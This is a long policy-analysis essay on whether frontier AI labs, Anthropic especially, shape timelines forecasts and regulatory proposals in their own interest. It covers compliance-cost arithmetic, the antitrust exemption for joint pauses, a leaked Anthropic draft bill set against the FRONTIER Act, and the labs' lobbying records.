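Whether a slowdown helps the leading lab depends on its design. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of the next lab. If every lab works at half speed, the second lab needs twelve months to reach the leader's present level, so the lead doubles. If every lab agrees not to go beyond the leader's present level for a year, the second lab catches up in six months and the lead disappears. A leader that wanted to protect its position would ask for a speed limit, which is what Amodei has proposed. But someone who thinks speed is the danger would also ask for one. And a limit on recursive self-improvement might slow the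 leader most, since it has the best AI to do the research.

Labs may also have a reason to want a slowdown besides gaining on their rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that might each prefer that everyone slow down but don't want to do it alone. A lab in that position would ask for a law or an agreement even if it expected no competitive advantage from it.

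AI companies can also use short timelines to argue for public money to support data centers. Axios calls the AI build-out the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and the companies behind it would like cheap electricity and quick permits. Small developers that rent computing power would benefit too, so this support does little to shut out competitors. The main question is whether taxpayers and electricity customers would bear the cost. A voter who is suspicious only of forecasts that lead to regulation would overlook forecasts used to justify this support.

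### How a fixed cost falls on large and small firms

Testing and paperwork cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. Suppose complying with a testing law costs $15 million a year. That is 0.03 percent of revenue for a lab that takes in $50 billion, and 3 percent for a developer that takes in $500 million. If both keep a tenth of their revenue as profit, compliance costs the large lab 0.3 percent of its profit and the small developer 30 percent.

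Now suppose that lawmakers exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, the limit in California's SB 53.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 15% | 0% |
| $499 million | 3% | 0% |
| $500 million | 3% | 3% |
| $5 billion | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| $50 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The exemption protects the smallest firms, which would otherwise suffer most, but leaves the heaviest burden on companies just above the limit, which may be a leading lab's most serious challengers. At a profit margin of 10 percent, a company that grows past $500 million in revenue has to reach $650 million before it earns as much profit as it did just below the limit. Some owners might prefer to sell to a larger company. Lawmakers could make the increase in costs more gradual by phasing in the requirements or charging fees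 that rise with revenue.

A revenue limit also creates a safety risk, because a start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a dangerous model before it sells anything. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has argued that frontier rules should target large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Lawmakers who took that approach could measure size by research spending as well as revenue, which would cover such a start-up.

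Between companies of similar size, the added cost of a testing law depends mainly on how much of the required testing each already does. If Anthropic already spends $12 million on the required tests, the law costs it only $3 million more, while a rival that does no testing has to pay the full $15 million. Karpf's complaint about rules that match Anthropic's existing practice is therefore right in principle, but a $12 million difference hardly matters to a company with $50 billion in revenue. Delay matters far more, because if a new model would bring in $6 billion a year, each month that a reviewer holds it back costs $500 million.

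In *Against AI regulatory capture*, a column in The Alpena News, Erick Erickson objects that Amodei's September essay asks for audits but doesn't mention product liability. An audit is a fixed cost, while liability rises with the harm a product does, so liability would fall more heavily on companies with many users. Dickinson also prefers general laws on injury, contract and fraud to new rules written for AI. Liability is a better choice for anyone worried mainly about barriers to entry, but it has a weakness in the cases Amodei describes. Courts usually award damages after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe if the damages were greater than the company's worth.

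### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

A joint pause would be legally dangerous for the labs, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harms. But they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without considering their justification, and a pause looks much like such an agreement. Even a court that considered the safety argument might reject it. When an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure, the Supreme Court rejected that defense. Companies that lose such cases can owe three times the damages.

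An effective pause would increase this legal risk because it needs firm commitments, monitoring and consequences for cheating, all of which would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. The risk is real, although Hanley and Rao called the request for an exemption "a ruse". That doesn't settle whether an exemption is the right way to remove it.

Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in July, several weeks before Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier. Its exemption would let companies share information about listed dangers, such as model theft, help with biological weapons and loss of human control. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training or release of AI. Before starting such a delay, they would have to send the Justice Department a written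 description of the danger and the scope of the restriction.

*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) presents the bill mainly as a defense against distillation, in which foreign labs send millions of queries to an American model and use the answers to train a cheaper copy. Stopping this would help national security and protect American labs' sales. Google and several AI safety groups endorsed the bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI were not listed as endorsers.

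Just Security's defense of the bill comes from people who advised its sponsors. They report that, because of antitrust concerns, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have not even discussed how to counter distillation. They consider abuse highly unlikely because a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to reduce a listed danger. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase those dangers overall.

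The text leaves more room for abuse than this suggests:

- The clause that rules out price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts applies only to information sharing. It doesn't mention agreements to delay. A price-fixing deal would probably fail the test of purpose anyway, but the bill could say so.
- Companies need only give notice of a delay. They don't need approval.
- The government must keep the notices secret, so customers and smaller rivals might never learn the terms of an agreement that affects them.
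- The exemption depends on the companies' purpose. A sincere delay would qualify even if it raised prices or preserved the leader's position.

Congress could fix much of this by extending the price-fixing clause to delays and publishing each notice once the delay ends. Neither change would prevent real cooperation on safety.

On its own, the exemption wouldn't favor the largest labs much. Any two companies could use it, and Just Security argues that small developers find the current uncertainty harder to manage because they have fewer lawyers. An agreement among the leaders would not bind anyone else, so a lab that delayed a model might lose customers to a company that didn't. The danger grows if another law keeps outsiders from competing. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said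 in September that companies were "asking for barriers to entry" along with the exemption and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of the combination. An aide should assess licensing and an exemption together, even if they are in separate bills.

Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. A few days later, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit alleging that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown that harmed paying subscribers. The Trump administration dismissed the industry's request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

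In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether the labs needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies, such as letters stating whether the Justice Department would challenge a planned agreement. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. An agency can withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law, so companies would find guidance harder to exploit than an exemption. Just Security replies that guidance would not protect a company from private lawsuits or state-law claims, and the subscribers' lawsuit suggests this worry is reasonable.

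Felstead suggests a cleaner solution, a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified dangerous abilities, although he doubts that Congress will adopt it soon. Developers who stopped would be obeying the government, not conspiring with each other. Officials would set the terms of the pause, which is closer to what Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked for in September. The leading labs would also find it harder to turn the pause into a private arrangement.

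### Gains that need no new law

Investors pay more for a company whose product they expect to transform the economy. Ambitious engineers want to work where they think the most important research is happening, and those who fear AI may prefer a lab that says it shares their fear.

Share prices now measure part of this interest. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. If the market valued a lab at $1 trillion, a 1 percent rise in its share price would be worth $10 billion to shareholders, more than 600 times the yearly compliance cost in the earlier example. The share price is therefore the first place to look for a financial reason to exaggerate.

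Anthropic also needed investors to believe in its future. Erickson estimates that it lost $10 billion to $15 billion from 2021 through 2025. A company with losses that large is worth a lot only if people expect its revenue to grow very quickly, and a short timeline gives them a reason to expect that.

Alarming forecasts have a less certain effect on share prices. A forecast that AI will soon do most office work implies enormous sales. One that AI agents might take over the internet also suggests a powerful product, but it invites regulation, lawsuits and public anger. Erickson, citing CNBC, wrote before the offering that Anthropic's filing would list the backlash against AI as a risk to its business. A company's interest in a higher share price therefore explains forecasts of rapid progress better than forecasts of disaster. The offering also gave Anthropic a reason to be accurate, since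 a public company faces legal liability for misleading its investors.

### What the critics stand to gain

*reverse regulatory capture* describes industry interests that complain of capture in order to block regulation. The tactic works because it appeals to people who already distrust large companies, including many who would otherwise favor strict rules.

Few of these critics gain from long timelines in every way. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, so it sells more when customers expect AI to improve quickly. But it loses sales if lawmakers decide that fast progress is dangerous and tighten export controls or slow the industry down. Nvidia therefore profits most when people believe that AI will soon be very useful but won't soon be very dangerous. Venture investors who fund AI start-ups are in much the same position, which fits Andreessen's bold claims about AI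 saving lives. Developers of open-weight models gain particularly from the belief that dangerous abilities are far away, because they can't withdraw a model after releasing it.

A journalist interviewing any of these people should ask when they expect AI to have a major economic effect and when they think it could cause a catastrophe. If the first date is soon and the second is distant, the speaker needs to explain why abilities that can transform an economy would not also be dangerous.

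Sacks's interests need the same scrutiny as Anthropic's. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* reports that he and his venture firm, Craft Ventures, said they had sold large parts of their AI investments. But in July 2025, Craft funded Vultron, a start-up that makes AI tools for federal contractors. The announcement of the $22 million round mentioned that a White House AI adviser had co-founded Craft.

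That is a conflict of interest, but it has more to do with government contracts than with frontier models. A testing law with a high threshold would probably not apply to a company like Vultron. Sacks wanted a federal override of state laws, and such a company might gain more from that, since some state laws cover businesses that use AI as well as those that train it. Sacks had left his White House post by September 2026, when he accused the labs of wanting to form a cartel, in a remark that Erickson quoted. Leaving the post would not by itself have ended his interest as an investor.

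### Forecasters outside the labs

Nonprofit groups need donors, though they often seem like neutral judges because they have no product to sell. Erickson names two investors in Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who also fund work on AI safety. He concludes that Anthropic's owners are paying for the movement that wants to regulate Anthropic.

Given this overlap, a legislator shouldn't treat a group with these donors as fully independent of the company. But the overlap is weak evidence of a plot, because someone who was worried about AI several years ago might have both given money to safety groups and invested in a lab that promised to be careful. A group's proposals are a better guide to whose interests it serves. The groups that wrote to the Senate in September wanted government to set the standards and said that AI labs "cannot be trusted with setting the rules". A company seeking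 to design its own regulation would gain little from that.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has a more direct financial interest. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible, and he runs an investment fund based on his view of AI. The fund gains if other investors come to agree with him after it has bought shares. But it loses money if he is wrong and it keeps those shares, so he has a reason to be accurate that a commentator without investments lacks.

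Aschenbrenner's interests also differ from Amodei's. A fund that owns chipmakers or power companies would benefit from public support for data centers and would probably lose from an industry-wide slowdown, while a licensing rule might hardly affect it. Large American investment funds must disclose most of their US stock holdings every quarter, so a journalist can compare his fund's holdings with the policies he recommends.

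## Checking what the companies asked lawmakers for

A company has to be more specific when it asks lawmakers for a rule than when its chief executive praises strong regulation in an essay. Draft legal text states who must comply, who enforces the rule and how quickly, so it shows which burdens the company is willing to accept.

OpenAI's dealings with the European Union show how much a company's requests to lawmakers can differ from its public speeches. In spring 2023, Altman toured world capitals calling for AI regulation. That June, TIME published documents from the European Commission's files showing that in 2022 OpenAI had asked officials not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. The EU's AI Act imposes heavy testing and record-keeping requirements on high-risk systems. The request may have been reasonable, but people who had heard only the speeches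 would not have expected it.

Private requests can mislead too. A company may ask for more than it expects to get, or leave out what it thinks Congress would never pass, and whoever leaks a document chooses which one. It therefore helps to compare a leaked draft with the company's letters on earlier bills and with its political spending. State legislatures usually keep letters of support and opposition on file, and federal agencies post most of the comments they receive. Federal lobbying reports are less useful because companies must list the bills they lobbied on but not which side they took.

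### The standard of proof

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the policy scholar David Moss set a demanding standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Someone who alleges capture has to show three things:

1. There is a public interest at stake, which the accuser can specify clearly enough for others to dispute it.
2. The industry intended to move policy toward its own interest and acted to do so.
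3. Policy shifted away from the public interest as a result.

To meet the second condition, a company must have wanted the policy and worked for it, not just benefited from it, though it may have acted in good faith.

The book also describes "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens regulation or gets rid of it.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The 37-page draft was last edited on September 29, about two weeks after Amodei called for slowing frontier AI development. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, pointed out that the word "Anthropic" does not appear in the text and that the draft has no sponsor or bill number. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, has since confirmed that the draft came from the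 company, describing it as a translation of its June policy framework into legislative language.

The draft is unfinished. Its findings section is empty, and the penalty amounts are blank or in brackets, so nobody can yet work out how much a company would be fined for breaking the law.

It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. This threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53 and the same as the one the EU uses to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A revenue test of $500 million separates the largest developers from the rest. As an alternative to the revenue test, the June framework had also covered developers that spend $1 billion a year on AI research, which would include well-funded start-ups with little revenue. The Chinese journalist 陈 (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, counted five companies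 that would now meet the framework's tests: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). 陈 notes that no publicly known AI incident has met this threshold.

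Outside evaluators would assess the largest labs' models every 180 days. The labs could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk, and the department could then ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model for an initial 45 days. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model. States would lose the power to make their own rules on safety disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but would keep their laws on child safety and civil rights.

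### Comparison with the FRONTIER Act

Critics compared the draft with a bill already before Congress. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft they had released in June.

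Anthropic had some part in the bill's origin. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state laws. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Trahan wrote that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos had motivated her to join him. This is very direct agenda-setting, since a company's account of its own product helped bring about a bill. But the bill was stricter in important ways than the one the company later wrote.

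| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | $500 million in revenue | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending |
| Size of harm | Over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 people killed or seriously injured | The same |
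| Evaluators | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | Need a license, which Commerce can revoke |
| Who can stop a model | A federal court, if Commerce asks | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to later review |
| State laws | Overrides rules on disclosure, evaluation and incidents; also bars states from suspending models over catastrophic risk | Overrides rules on disclosure, evaluation and incidents |
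| Updating | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or models | Commerce sets minimum standards and reviews those for safety plans every year |

Anthropic's draft and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) set the same harm thresholds, so the thresholds don't explain why Anthropic's draft is weaker. But the *FRONTIER Act* applies them to more kinds of danger, including chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and acts by an unsupervised model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them.

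FRONTIER, like Anthropic's draft, allows company payment. A large developer could pay the auditor who checks whether it follows its own safety plan, as long as neither has a financial interest in the other. The two proposals differ more in who may act as an evaluator. Evaluators would certify themselves under Anthropic's draft, while FRONTIER would require an organization that wants to judge the biggest labs to prove its independence from the AI industry and show that its methods are adequate. The organization could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, or if new technology made its methods obsolete.

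The two bills also differ in whether a model can stay in use while the government and a company argue. Suppose an evaluator discovers on a Monday that a widely used model will help people make a dangerous pathogen. Under either bill, the evaluator has until Thursday to tell Commerce. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary could suspend the model that day on a preliminary finding, and the company could then demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the preliminary order would expire after 45 days, and that a final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to prepare and file a case, and the model would stay in use until a judge ruled.

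FRONTIER is not stricter than Anthropic's draft in every respect. It lets Commerce raise the thresholds for coverage but never lower them, so if companies learn to build dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them. It also requires only very large developers to use a licensed evaluator. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the most thorough critique of Anthropic's draft, Hashim (2026) acknowledges that the draft handles some matters better than FRONTIER, including the security of AI companies, failures to contain a model, and the risks of automated AI research.

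### Objections and replies

Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected to the self-certified evaluators. Because labs would choose and pay them, he predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Even if careful labs hired demanding evaluators, the careless labs that most need checking could choose lenient ones.

Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". The draft would require the court to decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin noted that it wouldn't require the court to weigh the harm of not issuing one. He argued that this, together with the limits on the states, would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier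 model than it is under existing law.

That comparison with existing law is the most damaging one for Anthropic. A bill weaker than FRONTIER could still improve on current law, but if Calvin is right, this one would make things worse on the point its supporters care about most.

Hashim himself complains that Commerce could never update the rules. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, had recently said that AI might fully automate its own improvement within the next year. A company that expects such rapid change has an unusually strong reason to want rules that a regulator can revise, because Congress may take years to pass another law.

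Anthropic's replies changed over the following weeks. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a spokesperson first said the draft contained "sensible policies" that Congress should act on. Cimino then answered the critics in a long post, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) reproduces and disputes.

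On preemption, Cimino said that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He conceded that the wording needed work and promised to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He also said that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left states free to regulate. That is a fair point about passing bills, but it doesn't explain the ban on states suspending dangerous models, which goes beyond what FRONTIER's sponsors had needed for their own bipartisan deal.

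Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that a government could abuse it. He wanted a court to act quickly in an emergency, as it can when a workplace or a chemical poses an urgent danger. Mowshowitz replied that workplace safety law lets the government obtain a temporary restraining order without notifying the employer. He wanted the government to be able to suspend a model immediately and defend the decision in court afterward. He added that the government's only source of information inside the lab would probably be an evaluator the lab had chosen.

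Cimino's comparison would support a quick temporary order better than it supports the draft's instructions to judges. If Anthropic wants courts to move as fast as they do in workplace emergencies, the revised bill could let a judge suspend a model for a few days before hearing the company's side.

Cimino pointed out that Anthropic had taken the harm threshold from California law, though he agreed it was probably time to reconsider it. Mowshowitz accepted that the figures had always been a compromise, and thought they had become harder to defend since the attack involving Hugging Face, which showed that an incident could be serious without coming near 50 casualties.

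Amodei gave his own explanation on December 7, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He said that some congressional offices had asked for text and that his team had gone beyond the task by producing a complete document. He also said that the preemption language was too broad and that he had not read the draft. He insisted that the company's position was unchanged and said he would join its lobbying in person.

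If Amodei hadn't read the draft, it is poor evidence of what he wants. It is still good evidence of what Anthropic asked for, because lawmakers received it from people the company employs to talk to them. An aide who gets a similar document from any lab should ask whether the chief executive will publicly defend each section.

### Which charge the draft supports

Critics usually accuse Anthropic of wanting rules too strict for anyone else to meet. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Sacks was still making this accusation. Two months later, the loudest critics of the company's draft were safety advocates who thought it was too weak.

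Self-certified evaluators would be an odd choice for a company trying to raise its rivals' compliance costs. Suppose competition between lenient evaluators cut the yearly cost of a testing law from $15 million to $3 million. A developer with $500 million in revenue would then spend 0.6 percent of it on compliance instead of 3 percent. An incumbent following Stigler's model would want expensive evaluators with scarce licenses, which is closer to what FRONTIER provides.

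Some parts of the draft fit the usual accusation better. The $500 million threshold would require regular outside evaluation of mid-sized developers that FRONTIER would exempt from review by its licensed evaluators. 陈 argues that established companies could adapt to the rules at the lowest cost, while a newcomer would have to pay an extremely high price to enter. That seems overstated for a bill that exempts most start-ups and lets other developers choose their own evaluators, but a developer just above the threshold would have a legitimate complaint.

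The draft looks more like an attempt at corrosive capture. Its most contested clauses protect every large lab from the government, and Anthropic's closest competitors would benefit from them as much as Anthropic would. But the charge of corrosive capture still has to pass Carpenter and Moss's test.

The result depends partly on which public interest the accuser specifies. The draft is worse than FRONTIER at letting the government stop a catastrophic model in time, but by requiring a judge's approval it better protects companies from officials who would punish them for political reasons. Most people want both, so the accuser has to explain why the draft gives up too much of the government's ability to act in exchange for that protection.

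Anthropic wrote the text and gave it to lawmakers, which is strong evidence of intent and action. Policy has not shifted as a result. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed FRONTIER as pending in a House committee in September, and after the leak Anthropic promised to rewrite part of its draft. The episode is therefore evidence of an attempt to influence the law, but it would be evidence of capture only if Congress adopted the weaker terms because Anthropic asked for them.

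### Positions on earlier laws

One draft could be an aberration, so it is worth looking at what the leading companies asked for in earlier disputes.

**SB 1047**, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and accept liability for certain catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI said that the federal government should regulate frontier AI, and Meta warned that the bill would discourage open-weight models. Anthropic asked for amendments, including one to prevent the state from suing a developer over poor safety practices before any catastrophe had happened. TechCrunch reported that legislators made that change. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it.

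Those amendments come closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard than the leaked draft does, because a company asked for a change and the legislature made it. It's debatable whether the change harmed the public. Amodei later told the broadcaster KQED that he had worried that precise testing rules could become rigid and out of date in a fast-moving field. But that concern about testing rules doesn't explain why the state should have to wait for a disaster before it sues.

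A year later, California turned to SB 53, a lighter law based mainly on disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it, though the technology site 404 Media notes that it did so only after legislators had exempted all but the biggest labs. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already accepted similar European or federal commitments. Google and Meta left most of the public opposition to trade groups.

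New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with stronger terms than California's SB 53. Clark criticized that version as too broad, and the AI Alliance, an industry group Meta helped found, campaigned against it. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53 before signing it in December. OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support for it and called for a national standard.

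**The EU AI Act.** While the EU was writing the law, Google made a similar argument to OpenAI's request about GPT-3. It said the main duties should fall on businesses that put general-purpose models to risky uses, with fewer on the companies that make the models. In 2025 the EU offered developers a voluntary code of practice as a way to show they were complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused, saying it went beyond the law.

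Anthropic has been the most willing of the four to accept regulation. But it has usually endorsed a bill only after legislators softened it, and in 2026 its proposals to lawmakers were again weaker than the strongest bill available. The other three have more often opposed binding rules or tried to narrow them. The only part of this record that might resemble a campaign for rules so strict that only one company could meet them is Altman's 2023 licensing proposal, which OpenAI had stopped promoting by 2025.

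### The submissions of 2025

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what a national AI plan should include, and the companies' replies are among the clearest statements of what each wanted. The New York Times reported that Meta, Google and OpenAI asked the administration to block state AI laws and to declare it legal for them to train models on copyrighted material.

In its letter, OpenAI stressed competition with China and proposed relief from state laws for companies that voluntarily cooperate with the federal government. Google also wanted federal law to override state laws, and complained that export controls on chips burdened American cloud companies too heavily. Meta defended open-weight models as a way for the United States to stay ahead.

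In its submission, Anthropic forecast that "powerful AI", with intellectual abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. On that basis it asked the government to test models for threats to national security, tighten controls on chip exports, and add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027. The last request would have saved every large lab money. Even the company best known for warnings has therefore used a short timeline to ask for public support.

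That June, Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, as The Star's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025) reported. A short timeline doesn't determine what a company asks for. OpenAI and Anthropic both expected very capable AI soon, but OpenAI argued from this that America could not risk a patchwork of state rules, while Anthropic argued that states should remain free to regulate.

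### Lobbying and campaign money

According to federal disclosures, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on lobbying in 2025, while Meta spent about $26 million. Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI, so its total overstates its effort on AI policy. OpenAI and Anthropic have both increased their spending each year since 2023, when each reported less than $300,000.

Campaign money is a better sign of which way a company is pushing, because political groups usually say what they want. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes strict state AI laws, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include Andreessen's venture firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. One of its early targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored RAISE. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million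 on state elections. The same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

By those figures, groups seeking lighter rules had about nine times as much money as Anthropic gave. A voter worried about industry influence over AI law should probably look harder at the larger sum. But the totals don't show what the money achieved, and some of it may have made its targets better known.

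Pressure from outside the labs also matters. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes industry resistance to the audits in the draft that preceded FRONTIER. In Utah, a Republican legislator's frontier AI bill died in the state senate after the Trump administration sent a letter opposing it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then ousted a sitting senator. The bill's failure would count as capture only if someone showed that a company had sought the letter, since officials can oppose regulation on their own.

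### Two studies of industry influence

Wei and colleagues grouped the answers from 17 expert interviews by channel of influence. Fifteen experts mentioned agenda-setting, and 13 mentioned advocacy, which includes ordinary lobbying. Ten mentioned the industry's influence on academic research, and nine mentioned its control over information. The experts worried about weak or missing rules, which gives little support to the theory that companies mostly want strict ones.

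The study is better at identifying ways capture could happen than at showing how often it does. The seventeen experts interviewed are too few to represent everyone who works on AI policy, and they gave their impressions of an industry that keeps much of its lobbying private. The counts record only how many experts mentioned each channel, so advocacy could still matter more than agenda-setting. The interviews also predate the disputes of 2025 and 2026.

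*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, lists 27 mechanisms of capture drawn from earlier research and counts 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Many involved companies shaping how people talk about AI, or avoiding and contesting existing laws on matters such as copyright, privacy and competition. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape, and that the national interest requires speed.

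Those are arguments for less regulation, so this study supports the same conclusion as the interviews. But reporters write about conflict and seldom cover routine meetings where a company gets a clause changed. Two or more articles may also describe the same act, and the researchers decided what counted as a mechanism. Many lists of mechanisms include arguing in public against a costly rule, whether or not the rule is good.

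The studies' agreement is some evidence for their findings because they use different methods and have different weaknesses. The findings also fit the letters, submissions and campaign spending. A legislator who looks only for labs demanding heavy regulation would miss most of what the industry has asked for.

### The models withdrawn in June 2026

People distrust labs that ask for regulation partly because they assume the labs will control the rules they get. Events in June 2026 happened to test that assumption.

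At the start of that month, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, saw the order as a turn toward overseeing the most powerful models. On June 10, Amodei published his proposal for binding rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposal would bring new accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance. Two days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1.

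According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the order gave the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But OpenAI also initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and the article concludes that the country had acquired a licensing system in practice.

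Anthropic had quarreled publicly with the administration for months, and its loss of its best products for almost three weeks is strong evidence that it did not control this regulator. The episode is weaker evidence about incumbents in general, because a rival might have gained customers while Anthropic's models were unavailable. Companies also often gain influence over a regulator gradually, after the public has stopped paying attention, and secrecy would make that easier. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the review framework, so outsiders could not see what any lab had asked for.

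The withdrawal could also explain the most criticized parts of Anthropic's draft. Hashim reads the bill as the company's attempt to protect itself after a capricious government targeted it. A company with that experience might insist on a judge, a high standard of proof and a single agency even if it sincerely thought AI was dangerous, but those protections would cover careful and reckless labs equally.

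They might not even prevent another order like the one in June. Cimino said the draft would leave the government's export controls and other national security powers in place. FRONTIER makes Commerce's emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but it leaves open whether they could restrict the same model on other grounds. Legislators who want to end such improvised orders would have to say in the bill whether export controls can still be used to take a model away from American customers.

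## Looking for signs that interest shaped the forecast

A company's requests to lawmakers show which rules it wants, but not why its chief executive forecasts a takeoff. The accusations against the labs suggest three ways interest could have shaped the forecast: lying, motivated reasoning (sincere but self-serving belief), and selection, in which people who already have short timelines start or join the labs.

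Anyone who suspects a lab should decide which of these they have in mind before looking for evidence, since each predicts something different.

| What to check | Lying | Motivated reasoning | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views before there was money in it | No sign of the belief | A milder or less certain version | The same belief |
| What different audiences hear | Whatever suits the company | The same forecast, which drifts as the company's needs change | The same forecast |
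| Private statements | Contradict the public ones | Match | Match |
| Costly action | Only for show | Some, with excuses for avoiding the most expensive steps | Whatever the belief calls for |
| People who leave | Drop the belief | Hold it less firmly over time | Keep it |
| Companies with similar interests | Tell the same convenient story | Err in the same direction | Agree more than outsiders do |

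These tests can expose a liar, and they may expose motivated reasoning, but someone who passes all of them could still owe their prominence to their opinions. Forecasters selected for their opinions would get nearly the same results as forecasters with no bias at all.

Anthropic's recruiting offers plenty of evidence of selection. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously, and that most early employees came from the AI safety community. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore) reports that the company asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. That is a sensible way to keep out people who only want money, but the more a company hires for belief in its mission, the less an outsider learns from its employees'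 agreement.

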